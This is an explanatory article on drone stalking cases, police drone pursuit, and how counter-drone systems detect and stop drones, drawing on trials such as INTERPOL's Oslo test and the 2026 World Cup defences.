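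On 19 June she called the police, who told her, as they had in 2020, that federal law forbade her to bring the drone down. They sent her to the FAA, where officials in four cities passed her from one to another. The police were treating the flights as an aviation problem, but they could not charge a stalker under aviation rules. Smith explains in *Counter-UAS Technology* that breaking the FAA's flight rules is an administrative matter, not a crime that local officers can prosecute.

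Thorne's partner, Ian McNally, found the first useful evidence that same day, when he used a phone to try to connect to the drone's Wi-Fi and saw that the network's name contained the drone's Remote ID number. Two investigators from the sheriff's office, Erica Sly and Michael Shank, then walked the property with Thorne. They agreed that she was the victim of a crime but admitted that they didn't yet know what to do about it.

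Thorne also texted a friend at DRONERESPONDERS, a non-profit organisation that helps emergency services use drones. His colleague Charles Werner called the state police, who offered the sheriff's office a detection tower on a trailer. It arrived on 31 July. On 4 August the drone returned and circled the tower several times, but still came to the house three times. Whenever the drone appeared, the system alerted Shank, who phoned Thorne, and she could confirm that it was above her. On 23 August officers searched the home of Dustin Honeycutt, 39, and seized a drone whose flight data matched the tower's records.

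Honeycutt lived less than a mile away and had once serviced Thorne's chimney. He held a licence for commercial drone work, and he told investigators he did not chase people with the drone. Prosecutors charged him with eight counts under three state laws against stalking, spying with an electronic device, and entering property to harass someone with a drone. On 23 October 2024 he pleaded guilty to six. The court suspended his whole two-year prison sentence on condition that he complete a year of supervised probation, during which he could not fly drones or contact Thorne. His lawyer said he did not believe Honeycutt was guilty of spying with a drone.

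Smith writes that the family was harassed for four years, but police never established who flew the drone in 2020. They noticed a second, broken drone in Honeycutt's home, but their warrant didn't allow them to take it.

Smith, writing for the drone industry's trade press, gives the tower much of the credit, and Werner doubts that police would have solved the case so quickly without it. The tower provided proof, which investigators badly needed, that the flights were repeated and deliberate. But the first lead came from a phone, Thorne found the relevant state laws herself, and the tower arrived through a contact she happened to have and most victims wouldn't. The case is good evidence that existing law can be used against a drone stalker, but it doesn't show what usually happens after someone calls the police.

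### Other cases, and why nobody knows how many there are

Most stalkers know their victims, often as former partners. In July 2026 Italian police arrested a man in Appiano, South Tyrol, who had hidden in the countryside around his former girlfriend's home to watch her movements with a drone. Di Pasquale (2026), in *Si apposta nelle campagne e spia la ex con un drone, arrestato*, reports that he had already received a formal police warning about his behaviour towards her. After she made a complaint, officers caught him in the act and seized the drone, two smartphones and a tablet. Police had an obvious suspect, so the investigation was much simpler than in the Virginia case.

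*Techno-legal geographies* (Jackman and Hooper, 2025) collects other examples. A British court jailed a man in 2020 for spying on his ex-girlfriend with a drone. The same year an American, Jason Muzzicato, received a five-year sentence after using an unregistered drone to drop explosives in a campaign to terrorise his former girlfriend. News outlets have also described "drone hunting", in which a pilot follows strangers and posts their frightened reactions on social media.

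Jackman and Hooper note that drones rarely appear in research on domestic violence. One likely reason is that abusers have easier tools, such as a tracker in a car, which works silently all day and needs no pilot. Cahill (2024), in *Insights Into Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence*, surveyed 204 workers at Canadian women's shelters about the devices that abusers had misused. Smartphones were the most common, reported by 98 per cent of the workers, while 53 per cent reported location trackers and 38 per cent hidden cameras.

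Police figures are not much help in measuring drone stalking. Police Scotland's *Freedom of Information Response* (2025) lists 14,087 drone incidents from April 2018 to October 2025, but doesn't show how many involved stalking. Officers marked 551 of them, about 4 per cent, as crimes. The number of reports also rises and falls for reasons that may have little to do with danger. Reports doubled in 2020/21, when nearly half came from one of the 13 police divisions. There were still about 2,100 reports in 2024/25, but the number marked as crimes had fallen from 175 to 41.

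English police forces count drone misuse in different ways. Cleveland Police received 66 reports of it in 2023 but, when asked, gave no separate figure for stalking, harassment or voyeurism. The force warned against comparing its numbers with those of other forces. Greater Manchester Police (2026) searched three years of voyeurism records for words such as "drone" and found no cases. Dorset Police (2026) found two, neither of which led to an arrest or a charge. Such a search misses any case that an officer recorded as harassment or described without using the search words.

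In a public survey reported in *Invasion of the Drones* (2019), 30.8 per cent of 535 people said they had experienced some form of drone misconduct. That category is far wider than stalking, so the figure doesn't show how many people a drone has followed. Women were more likely than men to report the more invasive kinds, such as a drone peeping through a home's window. Many respondents wanted the police to deal with misbehaving pilots but were less sure that officers could catch them.

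The true number of victims is probably well above the police counts, because people who are told that nothing can be done stop calling, as Thorne nearly did.

### Scouting before a crime

Burglars may use drones to choose houses, but the evidence is thin. SBS's *Drone spying, nuisance incidents soar* reports that British police logged 3,456 drone incidents in 2016, including complaints of suspected scouting by burglars. The Independent (2016) obtained figures from 21 of the UK's 45 forces, in which 13 reports related to burglary and 257 to public safety or suspicious circumstances. These figures are a decade old and rest largely on what residents told the police. They could easily include drones that were seen before a break-in by coincidence, and they leave out any burglar's drone that nobody noticed.

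Drone reconnaissance before an attack is rarer but better established. The Christchurch gunman and one of the men who tried to kill Donald Trump in 2024 both used drones to gather information for attacks with guns. Islamic State also scouted with drones before it captured Tabqa Air Base in Syria in 2014, according to Paterson and Khalil. It is hard to say how much the drones helped, since attackers scouted their targets on foot long before they could buy drones.

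Much of an attacker's planning happens in private, but other people might notice a scouting flight before the attack. The difficulty is that it looks almost the same as a tourist's flight. Staff at a mosque or a rally site have good reason to report a drone that keeps returning to the entrances, but most of the flights they report will be harmless.

### What would automatic following add?

Following a walking person with a manually flown drone is hard because the pilot has to steer, keep the camera on the person and watch for trees. Automatic following handles most of this, so a stalker would need less skill and attention.

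The follow function is a poor tool for watching somebody secretly over a long period, because it has a short range, drones have short battery life, and it tends to lose its target. Most people outdoors would also hear a drone at 20 m or less. These limits are much less of an obstacle to intimidation, because a stalker who wants to frighten someone may want her to hear the drone.

None of the stalking cases described here is known to have involved automatic following. In Rockingham County the evidence points to a pilot, because the drone hovered at windows, inspected a detection tower and darted at a woman with a BB gun, which a follow function does not do. Honeycutt could have used a follow function while Thorne walked through her orchard, but nobody has reported that he did. Prosecutors had little reason to find out, because harassing someone with a drone is a crime whether it is flown manually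 or automatically.

Jackman and Hooper asked 20 lawyers about blame in focus groups held in 2022 and 2023. Some felt that when a drone follows someone automatically "there's no operator really", and asked who would be culpable. With today's consumer drones the answer seems fairly simple, because somebody has to choose the person and start the pursuit. It is harder to prove who that was, whether the drone follows automatically or a pilot steers it by hand.

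### When the police do the following

Police forces openly follow people by drone, and the practice is spreading quickly in the United States. Many departments want "drone as first responder" programmes, in which a drone flies to an emergency call ahead of the officers. According to Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in one of Techdirt's *surveillance drones* stories, the FAA granted 976 of the necessary waivers between 2018 and April 2025, then simplified the process. She says more than 1,000 public safety agencies had received a waiver under the new process by February 2026. Fewer agencies will be flying, because a waiver only gives them permission.

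Clark (2026), in *Being Followed By A Drone While Driving?*, reports that Flock Safety, best known for its licence-plate cameras, has signed agreements with several cities for automated drones that can follow cars. Xie and colleagues list border patrol, crowd monitoring and private security among the uses of tracking drones.

Werner, who arranged the tower for Thorne, argues for police drones with examples. They have shown rescuers where injured people were in burning vehicles and helped officers determine that a possible hostage-taker was unarmed. A drone can also track a fleeing car without a dangerous chase through traffic. At a remote border, it can find lost people or watch a group until officers arrive.

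Lipton objects that the programmes expand surveillance and data collection, even into places that patrol officers can't normally reach. Following a person used to occupy several officers, so the police had to be selective. An automated drone makes it easy to follow someone on a weak suspicion, and its camera also films everyone along the route. At a border, the software cannot distinguish a smuggler from a local resident or an asylum seeker, and at a lawful protest there may be no good reason to follow anybody.

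A couple in Colorado Springs said in September 2026 that a police drone had followed their car after a disturbance nearby (Wood, 2026, *Colorado Springs couple questions CSPD drone after being followed*). Police may have had a good reason, but people in a car cannot tell whether they are suspects or whether the drone is recording.

Much of the disagreement is about drones following people, rather than about drone use in general. In Werner's best examples, the drone only needs to fly to an emergency and hover there. A city could allow those flights and still limit pursuit to suspects in serious crimes, with a supervisor's approval, a short deadline for deleting footage and a public log of flights. Departments that want broader powers should have to show what the additional pursuits achieve, which anecdotes about rescues don't do.

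### Is the drone filming?

A person on the ground can usually see that a drone has a camera, but not what the camera is doing. The title of *Flying Eyes and Hidden Controllers* (2016), an early study of how people see drones and privacy, refers to another problem, which is that the person flying the drone is hidden. Even a drone hovering in front of a window may be sending live pictures without recording them. Investigators told Thorne that Honeycutt's drone had no memory card, and the only video they found on it showed part of a flight home from her property.

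Ben Nassi and colleagues, in *Drones' Cryptanalysis* (2019), developed a test for whether a drone's camera is pointed at a particular object. Compressed video consists mostly of the changes from one frame to the next, so a flickering light in the picture makes the drone send more data. The researchers flickered a light on the object they wanted to protect and measured the drone's radio traffic. If the traffic rose and fell in time with the flicker, the camera was watching the object. The test works on encrypted video because it measures only the amount of data sent.

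The test works on drones that stream over Wi-Fi, but it requires radio equipment and software that few households have. It cannot show whether anyone is saving the pictures. For most people, repeatedly seeing a drone hover outside the same window is more useful evidence than any technical test.

### What can a person being followed do?

Anyone in immediate danger should go indoors and call the emergency number. Otherwise, the most useful step is to record the date, time and length of each flight, where the drone hovered and which way it left, and to film the drone beside something recognisable, such as the house. Stalking and harassment laws often require a pattern of behaviour, which a single flight rarely proves. Some of the lawyers who spoke to Jackman and Hooper feared that even an extensive history might not meet the criminal standard, so it helps to start the record early.

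A phone app can sometimes identify the drone by reading Remote ID, the identification signal drones broadcast. Smith recommends installing one. The signal includes a number that doesn't name the owner, but police may be able to trace it. It also gives the operator's location, which is best left to the police to follow up. The trade site DRONELIFE assumes in its advice that people will first try to find the operator. That is sensible if the pilot is probably a neighbour's teenager, but risky if he may be a violent former partner.

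A report to the police should describe what the person is doing with the drone because, as DRONELIFE points out, laws against harassment or peeping are more likely to apply than drone laws. A caller who says "someone is stalking me" and gives dates will probably get further than one who complains about an aircraft. Finding the relevant law beforehand helps, as it did in Thorne's case. If the first officer says nothing can be done, the caller can ask for one who handles stalking or domestic abuse.

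A law against drone spying does not guarantee that residents will get help. Pennsylvania has such a law, according to HowStuffWorks' *Think a Drone Is Spying on You?*, but in August 2026 residents of West Brandywine, Pennsylvania, were still looking for answers about drones that kept flying over their homes. Local police shared their concern (6abc's *Residents, police raise concerns about recurring drone sightings* (2026)).

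Trespass law is of limited use against drones because it developed to deal with people who walk onto land. Jackman and Hooper describe UK trespass law on drones as uncertain. One court found no trespass by an aircraft flying more than 30 m above a property, and the law has not settled what height is reasonable for a drone. A victim in the UK may have a better civil claim for nuisance, or for misuse of private information if the drone has filmed her, but she would still need to know whom to sue.

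If a woman's former partner always seems to know where she is, the source is more likely to be her phone, online accounts or car than a drone. Checking them with a support worker is safer, because removing a tracker can alert the person who planted it. Support workers may need specialist help themselves, as only 12 per cent of those in Cahill's survey felt very confident about helping someone whom an abuser was monitoring online.

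Shooting at the drone or jamming it is usually illegal, even over one's own garden. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so damaging one can be a federal crime. Jamming its signal breaks communications law, and taking over its controls can count as illegal wiretapping. Australia also bans jammers, with narrow exemptions, according to Paterson and Khalil. Falling bullets or wreckage could hit a neighbour. A victim who brings a drone down could also face charges before anyone has identified the pilot.

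## How do defenders detect a drone and judge its intent?

Defenders use radio receivers, radar, cameras and microphones to detect drones. Each can miss a drone or falsely detect one. Judging the pilot's intent is harder, because a tourist filming a stadium and an attacker approaching it can fly the same model along the same route.

COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project that wrote a common test for detection equipment, reviewed 144 counter-drone systems in *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025). Radio receivers were the most common sensor, found in 64 per cent of systems, followed by radar (55 per cent), ordinary cameras (47 per cent), thermal cameras (35 per cent) and microphones (10 per cent). More than half relied on a single method, usually radio or radar.

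### Radio receivers

A piloted drone normally exchanges radio signals with its controller, receiving commands and sending back video. A ground receiver can pick up these signals and compare them with a library of known ones. A match may give the drone's make and model, and some equipment can also locate the pilot, so officers can go and talk to them. Radio passes through some obstacles, so a receiver can detect a drone that a building hides from cameras and radar.

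Detectors that identify drones by matching their radio signals to a library can recognise shop-bought models from the big manufacturers, but the library may not include modified or home-built drones. In a city, signals from thousands of phones and Wi-Fi networks also cause false alarms and make the drone harder to locate.

### Remote ID

US Remote ID rules require most drones to broadcast an identification number, position, height and speed about once a second over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The broadcast also gives the controller's location, or the take-off point for older drones fitted with an add-on module.

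Remote ID reliably detects drones flown by people who follow the rules or have never thought about them, but Paterson and Khalil warn that determined users can disable it. A missing signal does not prove bad intent, since American hobbyists are allowed to fly drones under 250 g without Remote ID.

Remote ID can help identify people who mean harm, because some of them take no precautions. A Remote ID number provided the first lead in the Virginia stalking case, although the FBI's Micheal Torphy said that the system catches only the careless and clueless.

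### Radar

Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. An echo from a drone 1,350 m away returns in nine millionths of a second, and a shift in its frequency shows how fast the drone is approaching. Radar works in the dark and can detect a drone that isn't transmitting.

A small drone reflects very little of a radar's signal, and the echo fades quickly with distance. At twice the distance, it is a sixteenth as strong. Birds return similar echoes, so a radar sensitive enough to detect small drones will also pick up more birds. Heavy rain, snow and fog can reduce the radar's range.

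The large radars that countries already have are often poorly suited to detecting small drones. According to *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026), a report from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), Europe built its air-defence and civil radars to track fast, high-flying aircraft, and they could not reliably track small drones flying low at night.

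### Cameras and microphones

A camera can show whether an object is a drone or a bird, and sometimes whether it is carrying something. But a drone 30 cm across and 1,350 m away would cover less than a quarter of a pixel on the 1,000-pixel camera used in the earlier examples. The camera therefore needs a long lens, which covers only a small patch of sky, so another sensor usually has to show the operator where to point it.

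Ordinary cameras give the most detail but work poorly at night and in fog. Thermal cameras detect the warmth of a drone's motors and battery, so they work in complete darkness, though with less detail. Heavy rain, dense fog or a hot day can hide the difference in temperature between the drone and its surroundings.

Microphones can detect a drone by its rotor noise, without a clear view of it. Their range is usually only a few hundred metres in ideal conditions, and wind or traffic can drown out the sound. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds, so microphones alone give very little warning.

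### What independent tests have found

In September 2021, INTERPOL ran one of the few independent tests with published figures, trying 17 counter-drone systems at Oslo's Gardermoen airport while airliners continued to take off and land (INTERPOL, 2022). Norwegian police flew unmodified DJI drones, and the organisers compared what each counter-drone operator saw on screen with the drone's flight log.

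The table shows how long the systems took to clearly indicate that a drone was present. The passive systems, which send out no signals, relied mainly on radio receivers. The combined systems used several kinds of sensor. The table omits one combined system because INTERPOL's report repeats that system's radar results in place of its combined results.

| Type of system | Tests | Median time to detect | Fastest | Slowest |
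|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 20 | 34 s | Immediate | 109 s |
| Radar | 11 | 65 s | 17 s | 106 s |
| Combined | 18 | 48 s | 9 s | 273 s (and one miss) |

The passive systems had an easier test. They faced three drone models in dry weather, while the radars and combined systems faced a single model in the rain. Even so, combining sensors didn't guarantee a fast result. In 273 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel about 4 km. The combined system with the highest average score failed to detect the drone on its third flight, which INTERPOL left out of the average. Including that flight would have dropped the system from first place to third.

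Two of the four radars located the drone to within 100 m on every flight, while the passive radio receivers did so in only 4 of 20 tests. None of the radars identified the drone's model or located its pilot. Four of the seven passive receivers showed the pilot's position, though one of them was wrong once.

Radar also produced many more false alarms than the passive systems. Three of the radars raised 25 in about 57 minutes of testing, or about one every two minutes. The fourth radar's figures are unreliable because the report repeats another radar's penalties for it. Five of the seven passive systems raised none.

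Much of this difference doesn't show in INTERPOL's scores, because a system gained 50 points for detecting the drone and lost only 3 for each false alarm. It could raise 16 false alarms and still gain points overall. The summary also miscalculates the radars' average score as 223, the lowest of the three groups, by dividing their total by 15 tests when the detailed tables list only 11. Dividing by 11 gives 304, the highest.

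These results probably overstate how well the equipment would perform in ordinary use, because the manufacturers' own staff operated it and the drones were popular models already in the signal libraries. A police officer using the same equipment a few times a year would probably do worse. Some companies could not finish setting up in the nine hours INTERPOL gave them, which it attributed mainly to their eagerness and "unjustified optimism". The results are also five years old, and both drones and detectors have changed since.

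#### The European test method

The COURAGEOUS project aimed to make such tests comparable. Its method, published by the European standards body CEN in *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), sets out ten situations, including a prison, a stadium and a sea border. During the trials, each drone carried a GPS logger to record its true path, and police pilots also flew unplanned routes. Some drones were home-built, which made the test harder than INTERPOL's.

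The method scores tracking time rather than the number of alarms. Suppose a drone flies for ten minutes, and a system tracks it for eight of them but also tracks a bird as a drone for four minutes. The system has found 80 per cent of the flight, but only 8 of its 12 minutes of tracking were correct, a precision of 67 per cent. The F1 score combines these two measures. It is twice the correct time divided by the sum of twice the correct time, the false time and the missed time, which here gives 16 ÷ (16 + 4 + 2) ≈ 0.73. A system that raised an alarm at everything would find the whole flight but have very low precision.

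Savage (2023), reporting on the Belgian trial for the defence publisher Janes, notes that several companies claim detection rates of 90 or 95 per cent. These figures mean little unless the companies also state the distance, the type of drone and the number of false alarms.

The COURAGEOUS project tested counter-drone products in Greece, Belgium and Spain. It treats the performance data as security-sensitive and has not released them, so outsiders cannot use the trials to compare products. One trial, described in *Courageous test methods for counter UAS systems*, did not rank the products, because its purpose was to check the test method. Secrecy makes sense when results would reveal gaps in a particular site's defences, but it leaves smaller police forces dependent on what sellers tell them.

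### Drones that emit no radio signal

Radio detection, the most common kind, doesn't work on fibre-optic drones or on autonomous ones that fly without a link, because there is no radio signal to pick up. A system that relies on it alone gives no warning of these drones and can't lead officers to a pilot.

Radio receivers are still worth having, because most drones that police encounter are ordinary consumer models, which transmit radio signals. But receivers can't detect a drone that flies without a radio link, so a site that may face one also needs at least one other sensor, such as radar, a thermal or ordinary camera, or microphones.

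Adding a second sensor doesn't automatically reduce both misses and false alarms. Suppose two sensors each miss 20 per cent of drones and each raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of harmless objects, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If an alarm from either one is enough, the pair misses only 4 per cent of drones but raises false alarms for nearly 10 per cent of harmless objects. If both must agree, false alarms fall to 0.25 per cent, but misses rise to 36 per cent.

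A sensible compromise is to let any sensor start a check but require confirmation from a second one before anyone acts. The second sensor should not always be a radio receiver, because a system that requires a radio match will never confirm a drone that doesn't transmit. Different sensors' mistakes are also partly related, since dense fog affects both ordinary and thermal cameras.

Sensors can also interfere with one another. Before the 2026 World Cup, the US Department of Homeland Security warned that uncoordinated systems could do this and leave gaps in coverage, according to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?*. Each venue had equipment from several makers and agencies, which was not fully integrated when the matches began.

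### Ninety seconds to decide

World Cup air defence officials put their decision window at roughly 90 seconds from detection. Warning time is detection distance divided by the drone's speed, so a drone detected at 1,350 m and flying towards its target at 15 metres per second leaves 90 seconds. In that time, defenders have to confirm that it is a drone, check whether it has permission to fly, judge its purpose and decide whether to stop it. If the camera operator needs 30 seconds to find it, the drone is 900 m away by the time anyone sees it clearly.

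Defenders who detect a drone 1,350 m away have 90 seconds before it arrives if it flies at 15 metres per second. If it flies twice as fast, they have 45 seconds, and would need to detect it at 2,700 m to have 90. The no-fly zones around World Cup stadiums extended three and a half miles, or about 5.6 km. Defenders who detected a drone at the boundary would have more than six minutes if it flew at 15 metres per second. But a pilot can take off inside the zone, and buildings can hide a low-flying drone until it is close.

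### One hostile flight in a thousand

Time pressure matters more because most alarms are likely to be false when hostile flights are rare. For example, officers might assess 1,000 drone flights near a stadium, one of them hostile, with a method that catches 99 per cent of hostile flights and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. The method will almost certainly flag the hostile flight, but it will also flag about 50 of the 999 harmless ones. A flagged flight therefore has only about a 2 per cent chance of being hostile.

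These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. If the same method were applied to the 23,000 illegal flights that New York police counted in a summer month, it would wrongly flag about 1,150 of them, or 38 a day. Officers who get that many false alarms will probably start to take alarms less seriously.

Raising the catch rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely help, because nearly all the flagged flights are harmless. Cutting the share of harmless flights wrongly flagged from 5 to 0.5 per cent would reduce false alarms from 50 to five. Making that cut requires better evidence about each flight, such as whether it has permission, whether it is heading for the crowd, whether it is carrying anything and who is flying it.

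Most of these clues are ambiguous. A drone may fly towards a crowd because its pilot wants a good photograph. COURAGEOUS found that a significant proportion of incidents involved drones carrying an unidentified load, which could be anything from a light to an explosive. INTERPOL concluded that most intrusions are unintentional, but that it is very difficult to tell during an incident. The pilot may be the best source of information about intent. If officers can reach the pilot in time, they can easily recognise a worried hobbyist holding a controller.

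If an alarm has a 2 per cent chance of signalling a hostile drone, it justifies pointing a camera at the drone and sending an officer to the pilot. Jamming or capturing a drone over a crowd puts people below at risk, and most of the time the drone would be a harmless one, flown by a tourist, for example. But if the drone is 30 seconds away and nobody has found the pilot, waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to stop it. Detecting drones further out is the most direct way to ease this problem, because it gives officers time to rule out the harmless ones.

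Harmless flights will probably become more common as Europe introduces U-space, a set of services for managing routine drone traffic. In *U-space’s effect could be catastrophic without effective C-UAS*, Butterworth-Hayes reports the European standards body's warning that legal safeguards should prevent most incidents, but not those caused by operators who ignore the rules. As legal traffic grows, those operators will be harder to pick out.

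### When the drone may not be there

On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport closed for four hours after reports of drones, and 190 flights were disrupted. By the end of the month, drones had reportedly affected six Danish airports, and in early November Brussels Airport also closed temporarily, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe on alert as drone and airspace violations surge across the continent* (2025). Many Europeans suspected Russia, but President Vladimir Putin has denied that Russia is running a sabotage campaign in Europe.

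Edwards and colleagues counted 144 drone sightings from August 2024 to February 2026, excluding those they judged to be hobby flights or spillover from the war in Ukraine. Sightings rose from about four a month to 22.5 a month in the last four months of 2025. The researchers judged it highly likely that Russia ran a drone campaign and likely that ships launched some of the drones.

Edwards and colleagues did not verify each sighting on the list, and they accept that some may not have involved a drone. They argue from the overall pattern, in which sightings clustered at night, near military bases and along coasts where ships linked to Russia were sailing.

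Other investigators who checked individual reports confirmed few hostile drones. The Dutch newspaper Trouw, working with Dronewatch, reviewed 61 sightings in 11 countries and found no confirmed hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. According to the Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025), only four involved confirmed Russian drones, all in Poland, Romania or Moldova, where NATO aircraft had shot the drones down or investigators had recovered debris. Edwards and colleagues note that several objects reported over Copenhagen were possibly ordinary air traffic. The Aviationist's *New Report Blames Russia’s Shadow Fleet for Europe Drone Incursions* (2026) says there is no conclusive proof that Russia was involved.

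According to The Insider's *IISS report linking Russia's "shadow fleet" to drones in Europe*, Dronewatch also criticised the IISS report, objecting that investigators had no intercepted control signals, wreckage or video, and that some of the cited incidents had already been debunked.

Edwards and colleagues reply that a low confirmation rate is to be expected when detection equipment is poor. They have a point, because COURAGEOUS found signs of a working detection system in only 5 per cent of the incidents it reviewed. But while poor equipment explains the lack of proof, it doesn't confirm the reports. They also suggest that a high rate of false reports fits Russia's aim of creating confusion. On that reasoning, both real and imaginary drones count as evidence of a campaign, so the false reports can't help to show whether there was one.

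Their evidence about size is also weaker than it looks. They take the night flights, and descriptions of drones larger than hobby models, as signs of military aircraft, but people are bad at judging the size of a light in a dark sky. A drone 30 cm across at 100 m looks as wide as an airliner with a 36 m wingspan at 12 km, and an airliner flying straight towards the viewer can seem to hover. A witness who mistook an airliner for a drone would also see it at night, often near an airport, and might well describe it as large.

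The evidence for some sightings is much stronger. In January 2025, Danish police officers confirmed up to 20 large drones over the port of Køge, which NATO uses to move equipment towards the Baltic states. In February 2026, the Swedish military jammed a drone near a French aircraft carrier and concluded that it came from a Russian spy ship. *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe* (Burrows, 2026) reported that July that Sweden was the only country with confirmed sightings to have blamed Russia directly. Evidence is plentiful further east. Euronews (2026) reported at least 28 incursions into Romania since 2022, 15 of them in the first five months of 2026. Russia probably flew some drones over western Europe, but the total of 144 is a poor guide to how many.

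Denmark's military has not determined what happened there. Its June 2026 evaluation found that soldiers' observations ranged from probable airliners to confirmed drones. It also found that Denmark had no validated record of normal drone activity to compare them with. Without one, officials can't tell whether a week with ten reports is unusual.

Better detection can make the problem seem to grow. Norwegian police installed a detector at Oslo's airport a few months before INTERPOL's exercise, and the number of drones it found surprised everyone, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Interpol tests counter drone systems at Oslo Airport*. Recorded incursions at American football stadiums rose from about a dozen in the 2017 season to 2,845 in 2023, probably partly because of more and better sensors.

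An airport that measures its ordinary drone traffic in quiet months will be better prepared for the next alarm. Staff can check a reported light against aircraft known to be nearby and save the radar track, radio data and camera footage for investigators. These checks take minutes, far less time than the four-hour Copenhagen closure.

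## How can a drone be stopped, and what can go wrong?

Defenders can send officers to a drone's pilot, take over or jam its radio link, catch it in a net, ram it, burn it with a laser or shoot it. The first two methods suit a crowded stadium, but sending officers requires a pilot within reach, and taking over or jamming the link requires the drone to be using one. The other methods work without either, but they are more likely to drop the drone or debris on the people below.

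A 1.2 kg camera drone that falls 25 m reaches about 22 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. In the cadaver tests, one of eight head impacts at that weight and speed cracked the skull.

| Method | Does it work without a radio link? | Main danger to bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Sending officers to the pilot | Only if they can find the pilot | The drone keeps flying in the meantime |
| Protocol takeover | No | Small, if the landing spot is clear |
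| Jamming | Only if the drone relies on satellite navigation | The drone may land in the crowd, and other radio users may lose their signal |
| Net fired by an interceptor | Yes | The interceptor may crash |
| Ramming | Yes | Both aircraft may fall |
| Laser | Yes | Burning wreckage, and a beam that continues past the target |
| Gunfire | Yes | Falling bullets and wreckage |

### Finding the pilot

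The Miami Herald reported that the most common response at the 2026 World Cup was to send officers to the pilot. The FBI's Torphy told DRONELIFE that a "Ground Intercept Team" of two or three officers interviewed the pilot, assessed the threat and could seize the drone. This was already normal practice. Autonomy Global's *FIFA’s World Cup Will Be America’s Biggest Counter‑UAS Stress Test* reported that the FBI had used physical or electronic means to stop only about 175 of the more than 1,400 illegal drones at major events in recent years.

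Murray (2026), in *One day protecting the World Cup*, describes how the US Coast Guard ran the drone defences at Levi's Stadium in California. Near the end of the match between Algeria and Jordan, a drone flew quickly towards the stadium. Operators checked its serial number against a list of approved flights while a police officer drove towards the drone with emergency lights on. Within four minutes, officers found the pilot, who wanted a video of the match.

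A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 3.6 km in four minutes, so officers on the ground would often reach an attacker too late. The Coast Guard's mission commander kept this drone away from the stadium in the meantime, though Murray doesn't explain how. An attacker's drone may also have no pilot nearby to find.

Searching for drone pilots takes a lot of people. In Dallas, police used their own drones to help the FBI find them, and the FBI's local chief said judging each threat required "a significant number of law enforcement resources", according to FedScoop's *Drones in Dallas* (2026).

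DroneXL (2026) reports that federal agencies detected more than 1,600 unauthorised drones during the tournament and arrested a dozen people. FBI director Kash Patel said in the U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement that "we took down over 700 drones". Since officers usually dealt with the pilot in person, they probably seized many of those drones on the ground. His figure is good evidence that ground teams can handle careless hobbyists, but not that the equipment can bring down 700 drones in flight.

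### Taking over the radio link

A protocol takeover system reads the signals between a drone and its controller, then sends commands that the drone obeys. The Coast Guard's counter-drone manager told Seck (2026), in *Coast Guard is providing key counter-drone defense for World Cup*, that the system's operator can land the drone at a chosen spot or send it back to its pilot. The system doesn't flood the airwaves with noise, so phones and emergency radios should keep working. That made it attractive for the World Cup, where host cities used products from companies including Sentrycs and D-Fend Solutions.

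A system that takes over a drone's radio link has to recognise the control signal and receive it clearly. Tens of thousands of phones and a large press corps make that harder. The Coast Guard had mobile teams ready to move antennas during matches. Fibre-optic drones and drones that fly on software alone have no radio link to take over.

In an FBI exercise outside a stadium near Huntsville, Alabama, agents about a mile away detected a drone and took control of it without firing a shot, according to Carrier Management (2026). The exercise shows that the method works, but the agents knew a drone was coming.

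The evidence from real events is less precise. New York police counted 97 drones "seized or mitigated" in the first weeks of the tournament, according to DroneDJ (2026), a total that combines drones stopped in the air with drones taken from their owners. D-Fend says that cities used its system extensively, and the police praise quoted in Route Fifty's *How the World Cup became a ‘forcing function’ for drone security* comes from the company's own press statements. Neither source gives the number of failed attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

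### Jamming

A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal with radio noise. The drone then does whatever its maker programmed it to do when it loses contact, usually hovering, landing or flying back to where it took off. Kansas City police had radio guns that could force a drone to land, according to Axios' *How law enforcement is stopping drones at the World Cup*. Early in the World Cup, the FBI reported 22 drones detected in the city's no-fly zones and 16 seized, but Axios doesn't report how many the guns brought down.

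A drone that lands where it is may hit someone if it is over a crowd. Jamming also adds noise to radio frequencies that are already crowded at a stadium, and CSIS warns that one agency's jammer could disrupt another's emergency radio network.

Counter-drone equipment can also interfere with passenger aircraft. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. According to an FAA briefing cited by House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025), crews near Washington's Reagan National Airport received ten of these instructions when there was no danger of a collision, and abandoned three landings, in the first week of March 2025. Five weeks earlier, an airliner and an army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people.

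According to that briefing, the FAA analysed the radio signals and traced the false alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had switched on at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment only within agreed radio limits, which the Secret Service allegedly broke. The Secret Service also failed to notify the FAA, according to the briefing. Shepardson's *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* reports that Senator Ted Cruz blamed Secret Service and Navy tests on the same frequency band as the collision-avoidance system, and said they had affected at least a dozen flights.

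The Secret Service told the aviation magazine Flying that it had tested no drone systems in the capital region on 1 March. The denial could be true even if the FAA is right, because the Secret Service might have been using the equipment to protect someone that day rather than testing it. In their letter, the Democrats asked which it was doing, and whether the equipment was meant to detect drones or stop them. The incident is strong evidence that counter-drone radio equipment can endanger aircraft, but it may not have involved a jammer.

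### Catching a drone in a net

A net stops a drone by tangling its rotors, so it works however the drone is steered. Hand-held net guns need a skilled operator and have a short range. Dutch police trained eagles to seize drones, but this risked injuring the birds and bystanders.

The World Cup's net came from the DroneHunter, a six-rotor interceptor made by the American company Fortem. It fires a net on a tether and carries the captured drone away, which reduces the risk of falling debris, according to DroneDJ. It was the only system publicly chosen for the tournament that used physical force. The Department of Homeland Security bought a $1 million DroneHunter for each stadium. At Levi's Stadium, Chief Petty Officer Jason Garrett kept one ready as a last resort, with a bomb squad nearby to handle anything it brought back.

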